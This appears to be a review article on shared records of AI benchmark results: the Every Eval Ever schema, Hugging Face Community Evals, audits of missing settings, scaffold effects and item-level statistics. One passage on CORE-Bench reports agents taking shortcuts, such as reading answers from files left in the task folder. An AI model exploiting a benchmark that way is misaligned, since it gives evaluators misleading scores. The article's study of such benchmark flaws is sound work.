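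Nobody may rewrite or delete a record after the maintainers accept it, because changing or deleting it would undermine earlier analyses that used it. To fix a typo, a contributor files a new record, and the two records link to each other. If the whole record was a mistake, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a reason. Batzner and colleagues call these rules a proposal, since they had not been tested in a real dispute when the paper came out.

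In an invented dispute, a contributor files results from a public leaderboard, and the developers of one tested agent object that the leaderboard used an outdated harness. Everyone agrees on the facts, so a better schema wouldn't settle the matter. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to file a result with the current harness.

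Keeping withdrawn scores in the database preserves the history, but a program that doesn't check for the retraction label will count them. The "disputed" mark is even easier to miss, because it goes into `additional_details`, which programs may not read.

### Converters and validation

Few testers would fill in such a record by hand. Batzner and colleagues wrote converters that produce records from the logs of three harnesses: HELM, EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI.

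Converters rename fields, combine files and change some values. HELM spreads the information about one run over several files, which its converter combines. EleutherAI's harness records whether a higher score is better, and its converter reverses that setting to fill in `lower_is_better`. The converter also keeps the harness's separate names for perplexity per word and per byte. The Inspect AI converter cleans up model names. For example, it may change "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" to "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18" if the log includes the release that answered.

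Some of these steps are guesses. The converter for EleutherAI's harness infers the model's name from a string of settings. If an item in the log has no numeric score, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer wrong, so a logging failure could look like a mistake by the model. This seems inconsistent with the schema's principle for generation settings, which is to omit unknown values instead of filling in a default.

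Volunteers have added converters for 15 leaderboards and similar sources, including SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and AlpacaEval (comparisons of chatbot answers). These converters can copy only what the source publishes, which is far less than a harness's log contains.

Validation software then checks every submission. It confirms that required fields are present, that numeric fields contain numbers, that fields with a fixed list of allowed values contain one of them, and that any companion file exists. It also warns about likely duplicates. Contributors can run the main checks on their own computers before submitting, and a maintainer reviews each submission before adding it to the collection.

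These checks cover only the record's form, so a record passes even if Fenwick Lab types 0.21 instead of 0.12. It also passes if Arbor labels its own test `third_party`, or if someone sets `lower_is_better` to false, which makes Alder's low toxicity look like a bad result. A maintainer might notice an odd value, but nobody reruns the test. An outsider can partly check the result by recomputing the average from the individual scores in the item-level file, but the tester could have invented those scores too.

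### The size of the collection

The June paper counts about 230,000 results, 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* give rounded versions of the same totals.

The model total is too high. The paper's list of the 25 most frequently tested models includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Gemini 2.5 Pro also appears twice, and "Human" is listed as a model. Similar errors probably occur among less well-known models. The benchmark total has a similar problem. IBM Research acknowledges that many of the entries are variations on popular benchmarks.

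About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research preprints. So most of the collection consists of numbers from papers and has the same gaps as those papers. A much smaller share comes from the harness logs that the converters handle best.

Even so, rerunning everything would be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate a cost of about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with a more expensive one, assuming 1,000 short questions per benchmark and an AI judge for the answers. Tests of agents, which can run for hours, would cost much more.

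### Hugging Face's shorter record

Hugging Face hosts the Every Eval Ever collection, but it launched a simpler system of its own in the same month. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) introduced it on February 4. The system stores scores with the models on Hugging Face's site, and each benchmark's page gathers them into a leaderboard.

A benchmark's owner first adds a specification file, `eval.yaml`, to the benchmark's repository (a folder whose files have a version history). The file names the benchmark and its tasks. If the benchmark uses Inspect AI, the file also specifies how to build the prompt and score the answer. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the system's documentation, shows the file for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. That file includes the exact instructions for the model and names OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader.

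Testers who follow this specification avoid many of the inconsistencies that made LLaMA's scores differ. But Hugging Face doesn't require this much detail for every benchmark. The example for AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, names a different harness and contains nothing about prompts or scoring.

As with Every Eval Ever, software checks the file's format. It reported an error for ClawBench, a test of agents that use a web browser, because the entry for the evaluation framework was invalid. Hugging Face must also approve each benchmark before its leaderboard appears.

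The results go into small files in the model's repository. Only the dataset, the task and the score are compulsory:

| Field | Value for Alder |
|---|---|
| `dataset.id` | fenwick/safereply |
| `task_id` | default |
| `value` | 0.12 |

A contributor can add a date, a link to the source and a note such as "no-tools". The documentation lists no field for the temperature or the harness version. It also lists no field for the direction of the metric, so readers would already have to know that a low score on SafeReply is good.

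Anyone can submit a score for someone else's model by opening a pull request, a proposed change to the model's repository. The score appears on the model's page with a "community" label while the request is open. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, the version history shows who added or changed a result and when.

Developers have more control here than in Every Eval Ever, where a disputed score would stay in place with a label attached. If they dispute a community score here, they can remove it from the page by closing the request. Benchmark maintainers can now hide a model from their leaderboard, which also removes its results on that benchmark from public view on the model's page.

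### Two meanings of "verified"

Hugging Face's "verified" badge requires a valid token, which is cryptographic evidence that the evaluation ran with Inspect AI on HF Jobs, the company's service for running programs on its own machines. This rule was in force by March 2026 and was still in force in December.

A token is good evidence that a particular run took place under known conditions. It doesn't show that anyone repeated the run, so the launch post's claim that the badges prove results can be reproduced goes too far. The rule also doesn't stop a developer from running a test ten times and filing the best score. The published condition doesn't exclude the model's own developer, although Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes the field as showing whether a result has been "independently verified".

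The EvalEval Coalition uses "verified" differently. Its Evaluation Cards site displays results from Every Eval Ever, and the coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* explains that an organization earns the mark by submitting data through its own Hugging Face account. The checkmark protects readers from someone who pretends to be Arbor, but it doesn't show how Arbor ran the test. An in-house score for Alder could have the coalition's checkmark without Hugging Face's badge, and a stranger's score could have only the badge.

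Since June, contributors have been able to use another converter to send results from Every Eval Ever to Community Evals. The converter copies the dataset, task, score and date into Hugging Face's short file and adds a link to the full record. Readers can see the score on the model's page and follow the link to the settings.

The converter started with four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K. Before posting a score, it looks for existing scores for the same model and task, and reports a conflict if they differ. It doesn't compare settings, so two sound runs with different prompts will also appear as a conflict, and a person has to look at both. It skips models that have no repository on Hugging Face. Closed models usually don't have one, so the link is of little use for the most widely used commercial models.

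### Documents compared with linked statements

Both systems store documents, while a knowledge graph such as ORKG stores separate statements. Documents are much easier to file because harnesses already write their logs as structured files, and programmers know how to read and check JSON. A contributor doesn't need to learn RDF or find a web address for every model, dataset and metric. A document also keeps a score together with its test conditions.

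The drawback is weaker links between records. In a graph, a query can follow a model's identifier to its training data or to papers that use the model. Every Eval Ever asks contributors to follow a naming convention, but the names are still text. A program that treats "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" as different models will miss about half of the model's results when it searches for either name.

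The earlier query, for outsiders' results above 70 with harness X and five examples in the prompt, is harder to run on these records. The score is easy to check, and `evaluator_relationship` identifies outsiders if contributors have understood it in the same way. But the harness name is free text, and the number of examples has no standard field. EleutherAI's converter puts that number in `additional_details`, while other contributors may use a different name for it or leave it out. A reader can load the whole collection but has to reconcile the names before filtering it.

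The same slots make the schema flexible. *Cross-project result envelope tracking* describes how the developers of Drupal, a system for building websites, adopted the schema for their AI tests. They had planned a separate section for Drupal's data, but the schema allows no extra fields at the top level, so they put it in `additional_details`. Their records are valid, but only software written for Drupal's conventions can interpret that part.

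A graph wouldn't remove these problems by itself, since its contributors also have to agree on identifiers, as the half-empty rows in ORKG's comparison tables show. But it would let them record that two names refer to the same model. In July, the Every Eval Ever project was working on tools for shared identifiers. Its schema review then had 79 open comments and none resolved, and the metric identifier had more comments than any other field.

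### Results that don't fit

Even in ordinary tests, averages can be mistaken for individual scores. A multilingual version of MMLU has a score for each language and an average across languages, and the schema stores both the same way. A program that averages every entry will therefore count each language twice. One contributor to the review already had to guess which entries were averages and asked for a field to mark them. Another preferred nesting the individual scores under the average.

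A larger gap is that the record has room for only one model, while some systems use several. For example, a router may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or an agent may delegate parts of a task to other models. A tester can enter the whole system under a single name, but a search for one of its models may then miss the result. The maintainers plan to add support for these systems when they divide the schema into modules.

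Human-preference ratings fit only partly, because they come from contests and not from a fixed set of items. On Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, the expected share of wins for model A against model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

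The schema's basic unit is a run of one model. SciArena ranks models by votes on their answers to scientific questions, and the converter for SciArena saves each model's rating, rank and cost. The ratings predict how often one model will beat another, with a lead of 100 points meaning a win about 64% of the time. Adding 500 points to every rating would change none of these predictions, so a rating of 1,300 has no meaning without the other models' ratings. A reader who wants to know which opponents a model beat, or who voted, needs the underlying votes.

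## Do shared records make results from different sources comparable?

Two records that follow the schema Batzner and colleagues propose may give different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Their fields may contain enough information to convert one score into the other. They may instead show that the testers ran different tests, in which case the reader shouldn't treat the scores as measurements of the same thing. If the relevant fields are blank, the reader can't tell whether the scores are comparable. All three cases occur in the existing collections, but blank fields are by far the most common.

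### When one score converts into another

Perplexity is the best case for shared records. The two scores that Batzner and colleagues give for Llama-2-7B come from scripts that divide the same total loss L by different counts:

perplexity per token = e^(L / tokens) = 5.47

perplexity per word = e^(L / words) = 8.79

Taking logarithms gives L / tokens = 1.70 and L / words = 2.17. Dividing 2.17 by 1.70 cancels L and leaves the number of tokens per word, which is about 1.28. This ratio converts one score into the other:

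perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(tokens / words)

As a check, 5.47^1.28 is about 8.8. The ratio is an exponent, so multiplying 5.47 by 1.28 gives the wrong answer (7.0). The same ratio converts other scores on the same text, as long as the model splits words the same way. If a compressed version of Llama-2-7B scores 5.60 per token, it would score about 9.1 per word.

The ratio doesn't carry over to other models. For OPT-6.7B, the same calculation gives only 1.05 tokens per word. Applying Llama's exponent to OPT's perplexity of 10.86 per token would give about 21 per word, when the correct value is 12.29. The unit also affects how the models compare. OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word. The per-word comparison is fairer because both models had to predict the same words.

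The formula assumes that L is the same in both scripts, as Batzner and colleagues report it was. If one script cleaned the text differently or gave the model less context for each prediction, L would change and the formula would give a wrong answer with no sign of the error. A careful reader would count the tokens and words directly instead of working backwards from the scores.

Few benchmark results can be converted this easily. For example, no formula converts one of LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores into the other. The perplexity scores can be converted because both are calculated from the same measurement with simple arithmetic.

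Even when two scores come from the same answers, there may be no formula for converting one into the other. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) scored twelve models' answers to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation in two ways, by strict text matching and by another AI model's judgment. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.273, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. One model had the same score under both rules but ranked eight places lower under the AI judge, because the judge gave other models higher scores than text matching did.

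*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that different rules for extracting the final answer from identical outputs could change a score by up to 79.7 points. If records name the scoring rule, readers can see when scores may differ for this reason, but someone still has to rescore the original outputs with the same rule to remove the difference.

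### When the software around the model differs

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and lets it work in steps. Records of agent tests often show clearly that two scores shouldn't be read as a comparison of models. These are results from *CocoaBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose digital agents, as stored in Every Eval Ever:

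| Model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Average time per task | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 45.1% | 378 seconds | $0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 45.1% | 502 seconds | $1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | Cocoa Agent | 36.6% | 597 seconds | $2.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 34.0% | 694 seconds | $2.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 25.5% | 674 seconds | $1.50 |

With GPT-5.4, Codex and OpenClaw are equally accurate, but Codex is faster and cheaper. Cocoa Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, gets fewer tasks right and costs about three times as much as Codex. The gap between GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code is almost 20 points, but it is only 11 points when both models run in OpenClaw.

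On CORE-Bench Hard, the scaffold even changes which model wins. The benchmark gives an agent the code and data from a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used it to test many models with one standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. In December 2025, the leaderboard's team reported new results with Claude Code in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

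| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |

Opus 4.1 scores nine points higher than its successor, Opus 4.5, when both use CORE-Agent, but 36 points lower when both use Claude Code. Cost doesn't explain the reversal, since Claude Code was cheaper for both models. The leaderboard's team didn't know the cause, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

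Whether such scores are comparable also depends on what is being compared. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on an agent benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold under the same conditions, the four-point difference can be attributed to the models, at least in that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold optimized for it, the scores compare complete systems. A company buying a coding agent may well prefer that comparison, while a researcher studying the models needs the shared scaffold. A record that names the scaffold can be useful for both purposes.

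### When the fields are blank

Reuel and colleagues measured how often records leave out basic settings. As of June 4, 2026, their Evaluation Cards site held 101,955 results for 5,816 models, from 30 organizations. The results came from Every Eval Ever, and the site's software grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For each combination, it checked whether the record contained two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, it also looked for the plan that the agent's software follows and the limits on the run. A single blank was enough to flag the combination. For an ordinary benchmark, the rule is:

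flag = 1 − (temperature filled × maximum length filled)

Each term in the brackets is 1 if the field has a value and 0 if it is blank. The software flagged 48,698 combinations, or 96.5%. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, so most flagged records lacked both. Every agent result lacked the plan and the limits.

The 3.5% that passed may not be comparable either. The check doesn't cover the random seed or the hardware, and for ordinary benchmarks it doesn't require the harness's name. Two records of LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores could both pass and still differ by 15 points for no visible reason.

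Developers' records were less complete than third parties' records. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the site had results from both the model's developer and a third party. On average, the third parties' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the developers' had 0.0%.

Developers do sometimes publish settings. Anthropic's recent system card, for example, gives its standard settings in a caption. But the caption uses the phrase "default sampling", which isn't a number that fits in a temperature field, and a converter that collects scores from a leaderboard won't collect the caption. The 0.0% describes only what reached the database. Reuel and colleagues argue that any platform using the same sources would have the same gaps. That is probably true, but someone who went back to the developers' documents might fill some of them.

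### When a blank temperature matters

Some blank temperature fields are correct, but the audit counts them as gaps. Temperature has no effect when the model doesn't generate text, as in perplexity tests and multiple-choice tests that only compare the probabilities of the given options. Some reasoning models also don't let users set the temperature.

A record that omits the temperature is defective when the harness samples answers. HELM uses a temperature of 1.0 on WikiFact, a test of factual recall, and only about 92% of individual scores matched when Batzner and colleagues repeated the test. Someone who didn't know the temperature might blame the mismatches on a software error. The maximum output length matters more often, because a limit that cuts off a model's reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

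A better audit would therefore decide which fields apply to each result before counting the blanks. The schema could help by distinguishing "not applicable" from "not reported". Currently, a researcher who discards every record without a temperature will also discard sound multiple-choice results, and may be left with an unrepresentative sample of benchmarks.

### Fill rates across the collection

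Batzner and colleagues calculated how often the 31 harnesses and reporting formats in Every Eval Ever fill in various fields:

| Field | Average fill rate |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Address of the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length | 23% |
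| Number of model parameters | 3% |
| Model license | 3% |

These averages make the records look more complete than they are, because they give every format the same weight, whether it supplied five results or 100,000. If each result counts equally, the platform is missing or "unknown" in about 99% of cases, not 73%, because a few large sources, above all alphaXiv, supply most of the results. The 23% shows what converters can achieve when a source publishes its settings, but a randomly chosen record is much less likely to include a temperature.

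### Reasoning mode in academic papers

Since so many records come from papers, the papers' contents matter. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reviewed studies that test language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. An AI model selected 18,574 studies from 112,303 candidates and extracted their details. Unlike the Evaluation Cards audit, *Frontier Lag* counted a setting as missing only if it applied to the model being tested.

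One of these settings is the reasoning mode, which determines whether a model works through a problem before it answers. Among papers on models that can reason, only 23 of 1,044 abstracts (2.2%) disclosed whether the mode was on. Abstracts are short, so the full texts are a fairer test, and 111 of 524 (21.2%) disclosed it.

The missing information is relevant because, without it, readers of nearly four out of five full texts can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or a feature that the researchers left turned off.

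Disclosure varied a lot between settings. About 72% of full texts described the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to tools. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.18%) disclosed every setting that applied. That share rose from 0.6% for papers from 2023 to 3.0% for those from early 2026.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor could get machine-readable full texts for only about a quarter of the papers, and the AI model that read them will have made some mistakes. But the model would have to have missed a great many disclosures for the overall finding to change.

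### Matching names across sources

Before software can compare two results, it has to work out that they concern the same model, benchmark and metric. Every Eval Ever leaves this to its users. Evaluation Cards has a separate program for it, which tries these steps in order and stops at the first match:

1. It looks for the exact name in a table of known aliases.
2. It ignores capital letters, spaces and punctuation, so that "MMLU-Pro", "mmlu pro" and "mmlu/pro" become the same name.
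3. It removes a few known endings, such as those for compressed versions of a model.
4. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and marks it for a person to review.

Ignoring punctuation would join "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which Every Eval Ever counts separately. Removing endings from model names, such as those that mark compressed versions, is riskier because compression can make a model worse, and people use perplexity to measure how much. If the program files a compressed model under the name of the original, two correct scores may appear to conflict. The program also keeps the name as first recorded, so a careful reader can still separate the scores.

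The program similarly files dated releases, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", under the model name, GPT-4o, and stores the date in a separate field. Readers can then search for all GPT-4o results or only those for one release.

Benchmark names are harder because one name can refer to several things. "MATH" might mean a whole group of mathematics tests, one of them, or the algebra questions in one of them. Evaluation Cards therefore gives each score a path with five levels. Reuel and colleagues illustrate it with the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH:

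| Level | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path also helps with averages, which are easy to count twice in Every Eval Ever. One HELM record for GPT-4o contains scores on five benchmarks, including 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, and a mean of 0.634. Evaluation Cards splits the record into six results and labels the mean as a summary so that it doesn't count as another benchmark. It also keeps HELM's name for the MMLU-Pro metric, "COT correct", instead of changing it to "accuracy". COT stands for chain of thought, meaning that the model reasons in writing before it answers, so HELM's name preserves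 a test condition that "accuracy" would omit.

To check the matching, Reuel and colleagues hand-labeled the program's answers for 200 random examples of each type. The program was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the errors were independent, it would get all three right for about 66% of results. Accuracy on new data could be lower, because the team had refined the matching rules on the same collection.

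Sometimes a source names a model too vaguely for any program to identify it. Gringras and Salahshoor found 810 papers from 2025 in which the best model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 of them named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the rest just said "ChatGPT", which has run on many different models. In their main analysis, the researchers treated an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the typical study tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, on an index that combines many benchmarks. When they instead guessed the version from the date, the gap fell to 9.01. Both choices are defensible, and anyone building a database has to make one of them or leave the model's name unresolved.

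### How often do sources disagree?

The Evaluation Cards site lists 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and for 98.2% of them only one party has reported a result, so nobody can check those scores against a second source, however complete the records are. The true share may be slightly lower, since the matching program sometimes splits one benchmark into two.

Reuel and colleagues give two rates of disagreement for the remaining 1.8%. Scores diverge in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters, and in 94 of 181 "metric groups" (51.9%). The rates differ because they have different denominators.

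About 900 model-benchmark pairs have several reporters, and the 7.2% with disagreements come to about 65. But two organizations can report on the same model and benchmark without giving scores for the same metric, which leaves nothing to compare. A metric group is a case where they did give scores for the same metric. Even if each of the 181 groups belonged to a different pair, they would cover only 181 of the 900 pairs. The software therefore had no two scores to compare in at least 700 pairs, yet the 7.2% is calculated as if the sources agreed on them. There are more disagreements among groups (94) than among pairs (about 65) because one pair can have several metrics.

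For someone who has found two scores on the same metric, 51.9% is the relevant figure for how likely they are to conflict. It still isn't a good estimate for AI results in general, because organizations choose which models to retest and 181 groups is a small sample.

Some of the conflicts may also be matching errors. Reuel and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models ranging from 1 to 90 billion parameters, and the example doesn't include a size. The two organizations may have tested different models.

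The definition of disagreement is crude as well. The software flags two scores if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range:

(highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) > 0.05

On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, the software flags differences of more than five points, regardless of the number of questions. CORE-Bench Hard has only 45 tasks. If an agent has an even chance of solving each one, two runs with identical settings would differ by more than five points about 60% of the time by chance alone. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a three-point difference would be far too large to be due to chance, but the software wouldn't flag it.

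The threshold also works badly near the top of the scale. Scores of 95% and 99% don't trigger a flag, although a score of 95% means five times as many errors. The threshold can't be applied to a metric with no upper limit, such as perplexity. A better test would compare the difference with its standard error, but only 30% of formats on average supply the number of samples needed to judge the uncertainty. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the signal doesn't account for sampling variation and suggest separate thresholds for each metric as a future extension.

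When the software flags a conflict, it lists the settings that differ, such as the temperature or the number of examples in the prompt. Those settings may not have caused the conflict, because the cause could be something that neither record mentions.

### Common protocols and reruns

Given these gaps, critics can argue that records are the wrong tool for comparing models. In their view, a proper comparison requires testing both models under the same protocol. If the existing scores come from different protocols, the tests have to be rerun, however well the old scores are labeled.

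The cybersecurity audit, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, takes this approach by running ten models through one standardized harness and extracting their answers with the same procedure. This removes the kind of difference that reached 79.7 points. The procedure uses a language model to find the answer in a badly formatted reply. Not everyone would make that choice, and it would be wrong for a benchmark meant to test whether models follow formatting instructions.

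A common protocol can also favor some models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team had assumed that they could swap models within one scaffold. After Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code, they began to consider choosing scaffolds that suit particular models. That would give a better idea of what each model can do, but differences in scores could then come from the scaffolds as well as the models.

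CORE-Bench also shows how much a rerun can reveal that the stored records don't. Nicholas Carlini, who submitted the Claude Code result, noticed that the benchmark had marked some correct answers as wrong, in some cases because of tiny rounding differences. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team checked the answers by hand, accepted eight that the grader had rejected, and dropped one task that was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95%. The leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page now describes the benchmark as solved.

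Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then examined the agents' logs more thoroughly. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers that an agent could read from files left in the folder. They repaired or removed these tasks, added ten new ones and ran the tests again on the resulting set of 39:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold |
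|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) |

For Opus 4.5, Claude Code's advantage shrank from 36 points to eight, a difference that could be due to chance with so few tasks. Anyone who relied on the old records would have greatly overestimated it. The scaffold still mattered for GPT-5.4, which gained almost 44 points in OpenAI's Codex CLI, while Opus 4.6 did slightly better in CORE-Agent. The old records listed the model, scaffold and score correctly. Recording more settings wouldn't have helped, because the faults were in the benchmark.

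The best defense of records is that they help people decide what to rerun, since nobody can rerun everything. The schema allows testers to use a common protocol, and a shared database can show where they didn't. The 94 groups of conflicting results are candidates for reruns. Batzner and colleagues estimate that one run of a mid-priced model on 1,000 short questions, with an AI judge, costs about $0.96. If all 94 groups were tests of this kind and the models were still available, one new run for each group would cost less than $100. There was also a clue in the CORE-Bench results, where Opus 4.5 unexpectedly scored lower than its predecessor in the same scaffold.

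But a database can flag a conflict only if it has at least two scores, and for 98.2% of pairs it has results from just one party. Most of those results come from outside testers. The share that only the developer has reported is highest for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Agent tests are also expensive to repeat. In the CORE-Bench Hard records that Batzner and colleagues list, a single run cost between $68 and $412.

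## What do records of every test question add to an overall score?

People found the faults in CORE-Bench by looking at individual tasks. An aggregate score of 78% doesn't show which tasks the model failed or whether the grader marked them correctly. Item-level records keep the model's answer and score on each item, so a reader can identify the failed tasks and check the grading.

Anyone with these records can recalculate a result without running the model again, and the simplest reason to do so is to check the reported score. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, checked scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Only 41 of the runs came with a reported score, and in two of those the score did not match the task-level files.

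People can also recalculate the score by applying a different scoring rule to the stored answers, leaving out faulty items, or averaging over one subject or language. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculated SWE-bench scores so that every software project counted equally, however many tasks it contributed. Among the 45 possible pairs of the top ten submissions, the gap between the two submissions' scores changed by at least one point in 38 pairs and by at least five points in seven.

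The uses of per-question records depend on what the tester kept. Someone with only a 1 or 0 for each question can reweight the questions but can't rescore the answers.

### Error bars

A benchmark's items are a sample of the questions that its designers could have asked, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a share s of correct answers on n items:

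standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

A score of 75% on 200 items has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 69% to 81%.

This calculation uses only the score and the number of items, so a benchmark table could already include the result. But the formula assumes that items are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. That correction requires the score on each item and a label for its passage.

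### Two models on the same 200 items

Suppose the invented models Alder and Birch take the same 200-item test. Alder gets 150 items right (75%) and Birch gets 140 (70%). The item-level records show how their answers overlap:

| | Birch right | Birch wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder right | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Alder wrong | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

A reader who has only the two averages would normally treat them as independent. The standard errors are 3.1 points for Alder and 3.2 for Birch, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.1² + 3.2²), or about 4.5 points. The confidence interval for Alder's five-point lead runs from −3.7 to 13.7, so Birch could be the better model.

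A paired comparison starts from the difference on each item: 1 if only Alder is right, −1 if only Birch is right, and 0 if they do equally well. The average is (15 − 5) / 200 = 0.05, the same five points. But 180 of the 200 differences are zero, so they vary much less than the scores do:

variance of the differences = 20/200 − 0.05² = 0.0975

standard error = √(0.0975 / 200) = 0.022

The standard error is now 2.2 points, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 9.3. Alder is probably better after all.

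Pairing helps because both models find many of the same items hard. If the test happens to contain a lot of hard items, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little. In general:

variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

Here that is 0.1875 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.0975, as before. The covariance is positive because the models share 135 correct answers, when chance alone would produce 105 (75% of 70% of 200). If they shared exactly 105, the covariance would be zero and pairing would not change the standard error. If they shared fewer, pairing would increase it. Averages of 75% and 70% are compatible with any overlap from 90 to 140 items, so readers can't do this calculation from a table of scores.

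Language models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. A reader without item-level records could therefore use the single-model standard error as a rough estimate of the paired one. For Alder and Birch, this gives 3.1 points, which is closer to the true 2.2 than 4.5 is.

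Wang also separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers per question reduces the second kind. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. It is therefore worth storing every attempt at a question, not just one.

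Pairing results by item can't separate the leading models on a benchmark when they solve almost the same tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analyzed the published item results for SWE-bench Verified. The top two submissions each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, 378 of them the same. Liu and colleagues then used McNemar's test, which takes only the items that exactly one of two systems got right and tests whether a coin flip could explain the split. (For Alder and Birch's split of 15 to 5, the p-value is about 0.04.) Among the top thirty submissions, the test could not separate any of the 29 neighboring pairs. That doesn't prove that the systems are equally good, but it means the results give little support for the order of the ranking. On a larger version of the benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, the test separated 14 of 23 pairs.

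### Repeating HELM's tests

Researchers can also use item-level records to find where two runs of the same test differ. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen HELM benchmarks on three fairly small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. They converted HELM's official records and their own to the Every Eval Ever format, matched items by a hash of the prompt and reference answer, and counted how often the two scores for an item were identical. Two different wrong answers count as agreement, since both score zero.

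The questions matched the official set in 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three were all on the product-matching test described earlier, where a newer version of a data-processing library had changed which questions the harness drew. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running HELM with both versions of the library. The old version drew the official questions, and the new one drew the same questions as their own run.

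The largest disagreement among the matched items was for Pythia on a test of reasoning from written facts and rules. All its official answers were empty and scored zero, while the local answers contained text and scored slightly above zero. HELM's settings end an answer at the first line break, and every answer in the official run began with one, so the software removed the whole answer before scoring. The official run apparently used a hosting company, Together AI, while the local run used Hugging Face's software.

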